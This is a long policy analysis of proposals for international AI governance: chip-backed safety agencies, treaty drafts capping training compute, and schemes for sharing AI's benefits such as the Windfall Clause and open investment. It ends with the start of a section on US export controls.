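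Energy and land attract data centres, and several developing countries have spare hydroelectric power or room to build. A company choosing a site can compare offers from many governments, so governments compete by cutting taxes. Once the company has spent several billion dollars on a building it cannot move, the host has some power to ask for local access to the computing, although a government that rewrites its terms after construction will find it harder to attract the next investor. Hosts would do better to agree on common minimum terms before companies build.

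Markets are the asset most like the trade limits in the Montreal Protocol. India has one of the largest groups of AI users in the world, and Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria are large markets too. If such countries together admitted only AI companies that accepted certain rules, companies that refused would lose future customers. This leverage is limited because many of these users pay little or nothing today, and a ban would immediately take tools away from local firms and schools. A group of buyers could play American and Chinese suppliers against each other, but only while both continued to sell.

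Cooperation on AI safety is the closest equivalent to the bargaining power India and China had in the 1990 ozone negotiations. A rule that binds frontier developers does less good if someone can run a dangerous model from a country that does not enforce it. Governments can also report new kinds of AI-enabled attack early, so that developers can fix the weakness before the attacks spread, but such a report, like a pathogen's genetic sequence, loses its bargaining value once it is shared. For now the threat of non-cooperation is weaker than it was with CFCs, because most countries have no AI data centres, although attackers can rent computing in those that do. The threat will grow if systems small enough to run anywhere become dangerous.

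A fund on the ozone model would suit this last kind of bargain. Accountants can estimate the cost of a testing institute or an incident response team, so donors could pay it as an incremental cost of joining. Recipients could hold half the votes on how to spend the money. The UN's proposed fund for AI could work this way, covering what countries spend on following the rules and leaving the profits from AI with the companies and states that earn them.

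## Proposals for an AI agency backed by access to chips

Countries that make advanced chips have a stronger bargaining asset in AI than developing countries do. A few firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea carry out the hardest steps in making AI chips. Since 2023, researchers have designed international AI agencies that would use this advantage by letting only states that accept common safety rules buy chips.

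*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), one of the earliest plans, gave chips only a small part. It listed tasks that countries might need to do together and divided them among four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would help experts agree on what advanced AI can do and how to manage its risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check that they did. A Frontier AI Collaborative, modeled on Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries, would buy or build advanced systems for countries that private firms serve badly. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the compute and model access they need for safety work.

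Ho and colleagues had doubts about all four institutions. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin compared with the 14,000 scientific papers behind the latest climate assessment. The Collaborative might not be able to share powerful general-purpose systems without spreading the means to misuse them, and poor countries face deeper obstacles than lack of access. The Governance Organization would have to give states a reason to join. One suggestion was to reserve the Collaborative's technology, or computing resources, for participating states. This would make help for poorer countries conditional on accepting rules, and later proposals made that exchange central.

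### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would judge governments, not firms. It would work in steps:

1. Regulators, companies and researchers agree on minimum safety standards through the organization.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. In one version, it must license the training of any model that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation), the firms that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
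3. The organization checks whether the state has passed these laws and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the state.
4. Participating states ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They may also stop selling chips and models to those states.
5. In a stricter version, a state must adopt these bans itself to earn its certificate.

The fifth step addresses a common weakness of treaties, which is that punishing a rule-breaker is a burden each government would rather leave to the others. If every certified state already has the bans in its law, they apply by default, and a government has to act to avoid imposing them. However, fewer states may accept this stricter version at the start, and if one large market left, others might follow.

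The organization would certify states mainly to protect secrets. Inspectors who examined a leading laboratory closely enough to judge its safety might learn how it builds its models, and that knowledge could spread. Under certification, each government inspects its own firms, so other countries must trust the American regulator, for example, to be strict with American firms. A government that could not afford its own regulator could ask the organization to monitor its firms, but would still have to impose the penalties itself.

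Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards and audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports, but it leaves enforcement to governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses foreign states against ICAO's standards and can bar the airlines of a state that falls short. Anti-money-laundering rules rely more on reputation. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) judges whether a state's controls achieve 11 outcomes and publishes lists of states with weak controls, which makes foreign banks wary of those states.

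ICAO and FATF differ in who consents. Nearly every state belongs to ICAO and can vote in its assembly. FATF has about 40 members, but it and its regional partners assess some 200 countries and territories, so most of those assessed have no FATF seat of their own. Ho and colleagues point out that many states outside FATF adopt its standards because they think it is in their interest. That is probably true, but it is in their interest partly because being on FATF's list is expensive.

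ICAO also helps states that fail its audits. After a 2016 audit found a safety concern in Kyrgyzstan, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and other countries donated courses, until Kyrgyzstan had resolved the concern. An AI body could likewise arrange for states to help one another until a specific problem is fixed.

The trade bans would be harder to copy. A country can protect its airports by keeping an unsafe airline out, but banning another country's AI products does not stop someone there from using AI to attack a hospital abroad. Customs officers also cannot easily tell which AI system helped to design a product. Restrictions on chips therefore matter more for AI than import bans do. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, since governments already weigh other factors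 in deciding who may buy, so a state could meet every standard and still not get them.

### Chips as the reward for joining

In a paper written in 2024 and posted in July 2025, Belfield made the reward more specific. The scheme starts with domestic law, under which governments would give extra scrutiny to any training run above a set amount of compute, at that time 10²⁶ FLOP. Regulators would prefer to act on what a model can do, but they often learn this only after training, while a company can estimate compute beforehand. A company above the threshold would notify its government, protect the model from theft, report on its data centres and share safety tests. Later, regulators might require approval before training or release. A company that refused to comply could not accumulate the chips needed for such a run.

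An International AI Agency would then harmonize and monitor these national rules. Unlike the certifying organization, it would look at firms and data centres directly, though it would begin with remote checks. For instance, an auditor could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips and treat a late answer as a sign that the chip was busy with an unreported training run. The agency would also promote research and access to AI, on the model of the nuclear agency's double mandate.

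The third part, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. For this to work, only the few countries that dominate the supply chain would have to take part. Stockpiling would not protect buyers, because chips go out of date within a few years. The restriction would cover less than 1% of high-end chips, so phones and laptops would be unaffected.

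Belfield expects states to join partly because they fear unsafe AI elsewhere. Once the agreement exists, they would also have a reason to join to keep their access to chips, whether or not they agreed with it at first. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin as a group of American allies without China, and accepts that critics might call this as unfair as the nuclear treaty. Large chip buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it.

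Belfield defends the proposal by arguing that the United States restricts chip exports anyway, so an agreement would at least give a refused country a way to qualify. That would be an improvement for such a country, but it is a weaker argument for fairness, because the governments making the offer also impose the restriction that makes it attractive. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the American order that had set the 10²⁶ threshold, so the scheme now lacks one of the national regimes it was meant to build on.

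### Treaty drafts since 2025

Other drafters want to stop some AI development. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a moratorium. A fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers human extinction a likely result of building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same level at which the certification plan would require a licence. Smaller runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about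 $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

Any state could join this coalition, but an Executive Council would govern it, initially with only the United States and China as members. Both would have to agree to new policy, and either could veto the technical staff. The council could invite other states to its discussions and later admit more members. Scher and colleagues justify this structure by citing the actual distribution of power and the speed of a small council. The two council members would also pay the regular budget.

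Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, subject to tracking, but sales to non-members would normally be refused. Both council members would have to approve each sale of chipmaking machines, even between member states, because a state could join, build factories and then leave. The council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips.

*Article III*, a variant on the website of the 2025 book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distributes costs and votes differently. If the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of its members decides. Every party pays dues on a scale adapted from the UN's, with a minimum and a maximum that the council sets. Contributions for training, test facilities and beneficial uses of AI are voluntary. Funding would therefore be assured for applying the rules but not for this help, as in the nuclear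 agency.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* instead proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The proposed members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Countries would thus be included because they are allies or because they have something the project needs.

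Several of these plans cover joining in more detail than leaving. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that NATO's members and China have signed an agreement to cap training, and recommends that a state give four months' notice before it withdraws. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice at once could be free of the cap by the time the new data centre was ready. In Finke's scenario, little besides reputation would hold a great power to its promise.

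### A small state decides whether to join

Suppose a country of five million people has no frontier developer and only one public data centre, with 500 H100 chips worth about $16 million at 2025 prices. Its universities want to train a model in two local languages, and its hospitals use American models over the internet.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP of training. At that speed per chip, the country's data centre would need under six hours to reach 10²², 23 days to reach 10²⁴ and more than six years to reach 10²⁶. Belfield's threshold would therefore never affect its universities. The certification plan would require a licence for training runs longer than about three weeks, but not for the data centre, which has fewer than 1,000 chips. The MIRI draft would require inspectors from two foreign powers to approve any training run longer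 than about six hours.

| | Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Superintelligence treaty (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board with seats for frontier and other states | An agency that probably starts with American allies | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| What the small state pays | The cost of a regulator, or of using the organization's monitors | The cost of a regulator and of tracking chips | No regular dues, but inspections and limits on training and research |
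| What it receives | Open markets for its AI products, help with regulation and a chance to buy chips | The right to import advanced chips, and some research and access | Normal approval for chip purchases, and use of existing models |
| What refusal costs | Markets for its AI products, and perhaps chips | Large purchases of advanced chips | All AI chips, perhaps cloud computing and online access to models, and possible sanctions |

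The certification plan places the lightest obligations on this country relative to its benefits. The country can leave the monitoring to the organization, and it gains if stricter rules on large developers reduce attacks on its hospitals. It also has at least a chance of a seat on the board. Its main worry should be the qualification about chips, so before signing it should ask for a written promise that exporters will not refuse to supply chips to a certified state for unrelated reasons.

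Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the country would lose little at first by refusing to sign. It already has its chips, and 500 replacements may not count as a large quantity. It would lose more if it wanted a much bigger data centre, and if it signed later, it might have to accept rules that others had already written.

Under the MIRI draft, the country would pay no dues but would give up a good deal of control. In return, it could keep its data centre without fear of what the draft calls "Protective Actions" by other states, which Scher and colleagues count as an incentive to join. But without the treaty, nobody would be threatening the data centre. The larger benefit is protection from a catastrophe, which the country would get even if it stayed out, provided that enough others signed.

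Help promised in return for joining might also not last. LawAI's *Treaty-Following AI* lists continuing to enforce benefit-sharing terms among the difficulties agreements on advanced AI would face. Inspections would begin when the treaty took effect, but much of the help would come later, when the richer members needed the joining country's signature less.

### When consent becomes nominal

Any state can legally refuse to join, so the useful test of consent is whether a state would sign an agreement that left it worse off than if the agency did not exist. That depends on how much the members withhold from states that stay out. Suppose a small state's position is worth 10 with no agency and 7 if it joins on strict terms. If members withhold only new chips, staying out is worth 8, so the state stays out. If they also cut off cloud computing and online access to AI models, staying out is worth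 3, so the state signs even though it would be better off with no agency.

The proposed penalties can escalate in stages. A ban on new chips takes a few years to hurt. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could, if necessary, also bar non-members from renting chips remotely or using AI models through developers' online services. That would affect hospitals using these services within a day, although they could still run models that anyone can download. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a revised draft adds that signatories need not enforce the ban against outsiders, but must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by those that do.

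Heavy pressure is sometimes justified. A state that earns part of its 10 by renting computers to criminals has no claim to keep that part. So it also matters whether the state refusing to sign creates a danger that the penalty addresses. Refusing to sell 100,000 chips to a government that will not say what they are for addresses such a danger, whereas cutting off a hospital's translation software would serve only to pressure the state into signing.

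The small state's freedom to refuse the agency's terms depends largely on whether a second supplier exists. If the agency were an American alliance, the state might buy chips from China, whose industry already makes some notable ones. If the United States and China ran the agency together, the state would lose that choice. The lack of another supplier would also make the joint agency far better at preventing a dangerous training run. A government that cannot buy chips elsewhere has a stronger claim to a vote on the rules. The MIRI draft gives other states the least say of the three schemes, although its coalition is the hardest to refuse.

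### Whether safety rules freeze the current order

An old complaint about the nuclear treaty, that leading countries write rules that keep everyone else behind, applies to these plans too. Critics of existing chip controls already make a similar argument. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Beijing-based body, condemns "technological blockades" by some countries and argues that they make states less willing to cooperate on safety. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who co-led that work, had also co-written the certification plan, so one can object to chip controls as countries now use them and still favour making trade conditional on safety.

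Some details of the drafts support the complaint. Finke chose the four-month notice period so that signatories could stay ahead of a newcomer. The MIRI draft gives its two council members control over who may buy chip-making machines. It also bans new training but not the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above the 10²⁴ level by mid-2025, and the owners of those models could keep selling them with no new competitors.

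The limits could also tighten for small users over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If monitoring had to keep pace, a 16-chip limit would fall below one chip within three years. To avoid this, the draft also restricts research on AI algorithms, including in universities that have never built anything dangerous.

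Supporters reply that countries without frontier developers have the most to gain from rules on the leaders. These countries did not create the risks, they have the weakest defences, and without an agreement they have no say over what American and Chinese companies release. The rules would also fall mostly on others, and a country that could never have afforded to build a frontier model loses little if a treaty forbids it. Belfield expects international regulation of frontier AI to concern only five to ten companies, and the MIRI draft would require the United States to give up its lead.

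This reply is convincing for small states, but less so for countries such as India or Saudi Arabia that could plausibly build advanced systems within a decade. It also assumes that the rules bind the leading states. The certification plan covers only civilian AI, so a leading state could keep building whatever it liked for its army and intelligence services. A treaty that exempts the leaders' most dangerous systems protects small states less, which makes it harder to answer the charge that it freezes the current order among states. Letting representation change over time would also help. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for whichever states are most advanced at the time, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, while keeping a voice for the rest.

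### Whether the powerful would build it

In *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas often writes about what "we" should do about AI. Chesterman replied in a 2026 review that showing why "we" need global governance does not explain why those who hold power would create it. Governments and a few companies hold different kinds of power, and both may have little reason to use it for a common purpose.

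The history Chesterman gives is discouraging. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. When states discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, they had neither the will nor the money for an ambitious new institution. Britain and the United States have since renamed the AI safety institutes they set up after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The Montreal Protocol shows that states can act without a catastrophe, but Chesterman finds far less agreement on AI than there was on the ozone layer.

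Chip-backed agencies would address part of this doubt because they rely on a power that governments have already used, but it is still unclear why a government would share that power. The United States can now decide for itself who buys advanced chips, change its mind and attach conditions unrelated to safety. An agency would take away some of that freedom. Buyers would gain from steadier rules, since a new administration can drop its predecessor's controls, as happened with a broad set of chip and model rules in 2025. The United States would need another reason to join, such as wanting China inside the same limits or needing other countries to help stop smuggling.

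Fear could change governments' calculations. Chesterman notes that concern about cyberattacks was beginning to do so in mid-2026, after Anthropic released a preview of its Claude Mythos model. But alarmed governments act quickly, and Trager and colleagues wanted states to settle the structure of their proposed organization within six months of a summit. Small states would have little time to bargain for votes and guaranteed help, and they would be bargaining with governments that could already cut off their chips.

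## Plans to share the benefits of frontier AI among states

Benefit sharing is any deliberate effort to give other countries AI resources, access to AI systems, or money earned from AI. One example is selling chips to states that join a safety agreement. Some forms would need a treaty, and others only a decision by one company. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares the options and the reasons people give for them.

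Dennis and colleagues identify three motives for sharing AI's benefits: development, technological self-determination and strategic interest. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could help some of them if they could afford it. In January 2025, a year's ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country. Technological self-determination means a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own needs, without undue outside control. The strategic motive applies to the leading states, which can use sharing to win customers, allies and signatures on safety agreements.

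The same gift can serve one motive for sharing AI's benefits and work against another. If an American company gave every clinic in Zambia free use of its model, patients would probably benefit and American influence would probably grow, but Zambia would have less control over its own health service.

Sharing may also be unnecessary where markets already spread the benefits. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, hundreds of millions of times. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its developer's online service cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices were falling fast, and if they keep falling, markets may make access cheap without a sharing plan. Markets are much less likely to provide a poor country with engineers, data centres or a share of the profits.

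### Resources, access or money

Dennis and colleagues divide what a company or state could share into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. Control and risk differ a good deal within these groups, so the table splits the groups further.

| Form of sharing | Who must agree | Who controls it afterwards | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The seller, the payer and any government that restricts exports | The recipient | The recipient may train or run a dangerous system unobserved |
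| Cloud computing | The cloud company and the payer | The cloud company | Misuse, though the company can check what customers run |
| Data and training methods | Whoever holds them, usually a company | Everyone with a copy | They help others to build powerful models |
| Training for engineers | A donor and the host country | The engineers, who may emigrate | Small, apart from adding competitors |
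| Online access to a model | The developer and its government | The developer | Misuse, which the developer can watch for and cut off |
| A downloadable model | The developer | Everyone with a copy | Nobody can recall it |
| Money | Shareholders, or a legislature that votes the funds | The recipient, once the donor has paid | Little directly |

Governments could pool compute, as European states pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN, or subsidise it for developers in poorer countries. But chips are of little use without electricity and engineers, and only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there, according to a 2022 count.

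Most of these options force a choice between safety and reliability, because a supplier that can stop misuse can also cut the recipient off. Future chips might limit how their owners use them, but Dennis and colleagues think this needs much more research. A recipient also may not want a machine that a foreign government can monitor. Narrow applications, such as a tool for spotting crop disease, avoid much of this problem because they are hard to turn into weapons.

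States and companies could also share the benefits as money, which a donor can't easily take back and which recipients can spend on clean water if they need that more than AI. But rich countries give sparingly. Only five of 31 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Companies may also be reluctant to give, because their directors have duties to shareholders. Payments to governments may be lost to corruption, while direct payments to citizens let outsiders decide who in the country receives the money, which the country might want to decide for itself.

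### A pledge on windfall profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits they earn. To avoid resistance from shareholders, companies would make the promise before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to people harmed by AI, such as those who lost their jobs to it.

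The donation would work like an income tax with rising brackets, except that the brackets depend on the size of the world economy. In the illustrative version, a company owes:

- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output;
- 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output;
- 20% of profits between 1% and 10%;
- 50% of anything above 10%.

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion ($24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The company therefore gives away $488 billion and keeps about 90% of its profit.

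The same brackets can be applied to a current company, Anthropic. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* gives the International Monetary Fund's projection of world output for 2026 as $123.6 trillion, so payments would begin at a yearly profit of $123.6 billion. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which is about $68 billion a year, or 0.055% of world output. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reports that its annualised revenue had reached $81 billion, or 0.066%, by the end of October. The pledge applies to profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so it would owe nothing. Even if all its revenue were profit, it would still be below the threshold.

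Alphabet, Google's parent company, would owe something. Its net profit for the first nine months of 2026 was $200.9 billion, according to Infobae's *Alphabet (Google) reduce un 25% el beneficio en el tercer trimestre* (2026).

| Yearly profit | Share of world output in 2026 | Payment due |
|---|---|---|
| $81 billion (Anthropic's annualised revenue, if it had no costs) | 0.066% | Nothing |
| $200.9 billion (Alphabet's net profit in nine months) | 0.16% | $773 million |
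| $1.24 trillion | 1% | $11 billion |
| $5 trillion | 4% | $764 billion |

Alphabet's $773 million would be about nine cents for each person in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues kept the lowest payments small to test whether companies would honour the pledge. But a company can enter the lowest bracket without transformative AI, as Alphabet would while still earning nearly two-thirds of its revenue from advertising.

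The amount owed also depends on whether the pledge counts operating or net profit. Figures in dpa-AFX's *Alphabet Q3 Profit Falls Despite 25% Revenue Growth; Cloud Revenue Doubles* (2026) imply an operating profit of about $41 billion in the third quarter, but net profit was only $26.2 billion, partly because Alphabet's shareholdings lost value. After four such quarters, Alphabet would owe about $390 million if the pledge counted operating profit, but its net profit would be below the threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that companies would escape the pledge through accounting choices or loopholes in the contract, and thought careful drafting could prevent only some of this.

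They also argued that the promise would cost a company little at the time it was made. They estimated that a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060 would bear an expected cost of about $650 million in present value, though their stated 10% discount rate gives nearer $1 billion. The largest corporate donor of 2015 gave $447 million in cash, so the pledge would be large but not unheard-of. The expected cost matters in American law because courts judge a company's gifts by what its directors could reasonably expect at the time. The argument weakens as large profits become more likely. Investors who valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026 presumably expect it to earn about $100 billion a year eventually. That is close to the level at which payments start but far below the $1.24 trillion at which they become large, so a board could probably still defend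 the pledge.

Many people would rather tax AI companies' profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but say the Windfall Clause needs only the agreement of individual companies and could send money abroad, while most tax revenue stays in the country that collects it.

The Windfall Clause is closer to redistribution than to assistance, because payments would continue for as long as the profits did, whether or not the recipients had reached a decent standard of living. But no principle of equality sets the amount, and the gap between countries could still widen. The duty also depends on companies' consent, so states would have no claim to the money and no vote on it unless the contract gave them these rights. OpenAI once had a similar rule, under which investors' returns above a high cap would go to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured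 in October 2025, and the non-profit received a shareholding instead.

### Shares for anyone who can pay

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving the profits from artificial general intelligence (AGI) with shareholders but letting people and governments worldwide become shareholders.

Under one plan, a single American company leads the development of AGI and sells shares worldwide, including to governments that the United States regards as rivals. No country may hold more than, say, 20%. All shares pay profits, but Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares 1,000. Anyone may buy Class A shares, while the company could reserve the other two classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The American government sets safety rules but promises not to nationalise the company, tax it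 punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Building some data centres abroad would discourage it from breaking this promise, because other governments could seize them in return.

Bostrom regards today's arrangements as a partial version of this model, since investors anywhere can already buy shares in several AI companies and their suppliers. In the paper's preamble, he says that he does not hold the proposal with very high conviction and developed it so that people could compare it with the alternatives.

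Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, to argue that open investment is fair. The coefficient is about 0.89 for the world's wealth, and he estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. If the American government owned the company and every American had an equal stake, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96. On this measure, open investment is more equal than nationalisation. Open investment would include a rich Singaporean whom American nationalisation would leave out, but both would leave out most people in Malawi, so the two models differ little for the poorest countries.

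Anthropic's first public sale of shares shows who can buy into a frontier AI company in practice. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic, Claude Maker, Goes Public After Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). In a low-income country, one share cost at least a month's average income. A government that wanted 1% of the company at the offer price would have needed about $15 billion, roughly twice what Barbados produces in a year. Small investors in Britain had a special offer, while others needed a broker that deals in American shares. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, and the banks gave priority to existing backers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

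Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more. He suggests that governments, religious organisations or charities could buy shares for people who can't afford them. That would help, but the sharing would come from the gift, because buying shares at the market price is an exchange. An investor with $100,000 gains a thousand times as much as one with $100, and both can lose their money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that an opportunity to benefit does not satisfy people's moral claim to benefit, and open investment is barely an opportunity for someone with no savings.

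Shareholders would also have no right to use the company's products. Bostrom acknowledges that the host government might restrict sales of the best systems to other countries. A state could then receive dividends while its hospitals were unable to buy the company's best models.

Dennis and colleagues mention a variant that would share more, in which a group of governments would set up a fund to buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. If AI companies grew rich by automating work that people in poorer countries now do, the fund would grow too, so it would partly insure those countries against the loss. The fund would be redistributive if the dividends went to countries by need or population, but taxpayers in the richer member states would first have to pay for the shares.

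### Benefits in exchange for safety commitments

In *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024), Justen considers how sharing AI's benefits could serve US interests. The US government could offer other states money, technology or protection if they joined a coalition on safe AI development. It could also use such offers to persuade competitors to stop risky projects or to help allies that supply chips. This could secure the American lead, which would let American developers slow down and do more safety work.

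Most of the AI benefits on Justen's list would leave the American lead intact. The US government could share models one to three generations old, or narrow ones for medicine and logistics. It could monitor or slow their use, and end online access at any time. Justen distinguishes this from sharing power, which changes the relative strength of giver and recipient, for example by handing over the weights of a frontier model or giving another state a veto over its release. To persuade China to abandon its most advanced AI work, the United States would probably have to share power, because China would otherwise risk giving up its own programme without getting anything lasting in return.

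Sharing technology can also encourage a race, as Dennis and colleagues warn based on models of competition. Suppose, for illustration, that a lagging state has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and that competing costs 15. It would lose 5 on average, so it stays out. If the leader shares technology that raises the lagging state's chance to 25%, that state would gain 10 on average, so it competes. The leader might then promise 20 to any state that stays out, which is better than 10. But if the lagging state sees only a 40% chance that the leader will pay, the promise is worth 8 on average, and the state still competes.

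Credibility is therefore the weak point of such bargains. Justen suggests small reversible steps, outside inspectors, and deposits that a state would forfeit if it broke its word. All of these might fail late in a race. If advanced AI made one state so strong that it could break any agreement without serious consequences, others might refuse a deal even if they liked its terms. Justen leaves this problem open. States might also speed up their AI programmes to be paid for stopping them.

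Strategic benefit sharing is an exchange, so it favours states with something to offer, such as the Netherlands, which makes chipmaking machines, and China, whose AI programme other states would like to slow. Malawi would receive little on strategic grounds alone.

### Whether sharing makes recipients dependent

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that bargains like these would help developing countries for long. They expect benefit sharing on its present course to strengthen the United States and China, which can use it to gain influence, as they do with foreign aid. Few other states can supply AI resources, so the two countries face less competition than they do in foreign aid, and recipients have to choose a side. Wiaterek and Snoeij also point to earlier failures in the exchange of genetic resources for medicines and in space technology. Developing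 countries remain far behind in space technology, although the UN has said that exploring space should benefit everyone.

Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing could become coercive. A leading state could offer to lift its own trade restrictions in return for concessions, or it could make a generous offer and change the terms later. For example, a tax office might replace half its staff with a subsidised AI system. Five years later, the former staff would have other jobs and the old procedures would no longer work. The supplier could then ask for something unrelated, such as a vote at the United Nations, and refusing would do the country far more harm than it would have before the office adopted the system.

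Countries that buy foreign AI can become dependent in the same way, so the objection does not apply only to sharing. It is strongest when the conditions of sharing stop a recipient from building an alternative, for example by requiring it to use one company's cloud or forbidding it to develop a competing model. Dennis and colleagues cite the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as a precedent. Some of the technology transferred under one of its schemes came with intellectual property terms that kept recipients from adapting it.

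Downloadable models make states less dependent on the companies that develop them. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, local governments and research networks in Kenya, Nigeria and India use such models to build tools for health care and farming. Critics rightly reply that users still rely on other people's infrastructure, including cloud services and datasets. But a model already running on a server in Nairobi keeps working if its maker stops cooperating, though it will fall behind newer ones. The maker also cannot cut off criminals who have a copy.

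Wiaterek and Snoeij do not reject benefit sharing, but they want developing countries to set its goals and find champions that can make demands. Their example is India, which is a huge market for American technology companies and might ask for frontier systems as well as the means to build its own. India could probably win good terms, but perhaps only for itself, as it did in nuclear trade.

### What governments and companies have done so far

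By early 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, no initiative was large or inclusive enough to count as a comprehensive global scheme. The existing ones were mostly small grants and loans. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million to AI for development in Africa. A partnership announced by the US State Department in 2024 pledged $100 million for training and access in developing countries, about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Both are aid, and the donors decide how much to give.

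Other initiatives are closer to trade. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, which helps foreign buyers pay for American goods, authorised between January 2020 and September 2023 nearly $8 million for purchases of AI technology. Microsoft and G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, planned a laboratory in Nairobi for local developers as part of a $1 billion digital programme in Kenya. Such investments can help the host country, but they also bring the investors customers.

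Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet connections and with AI applications for health, farming and public services, because these carry little security risk and leading states have commercial reasons to pay for them. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, so many of them could not use a shared model.

The more ambitious plans have not been carried out, except for open investment, which stock markets already partly provide. With OpenAI's profit cap due to be removed, Dennis and colleagues found no company in the AI supply chain whose structure obliges it to distribute profits above a threshold. No binding agreement on frontier AI safety is in force, so no state has traded AI benefits for such a commitment.

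Voluntary giving can still be large. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge in the third quarter of 2026 for a donation-matching programme, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The charge was more than twice what Alphabet would owe on its nine-month profit under the Windfall Clause, but Anthropic chose the terms, and no state has a right to any of the money.

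## United States control over access to chips and models

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to much of the world, and in June 2026 it also restricted sales of two AI models. It does this through export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before providing certain goods or technology to foreigners. Anthropic can't sell its best models abroad if the American government forbids it, although it could commit $2 billion to donations without asking any government. No treaty covers US export control decisions, and no other state has a vote on them.

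The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export controls and claims authority over chips made in foreign plants that depend on certain American technology or software. Nearly all advanced AI chips sold outside China come from such plants, so a Brazilian company that buys from a Taiwanese manufacturer still has to follow American rules.

### Three tiers and a cap

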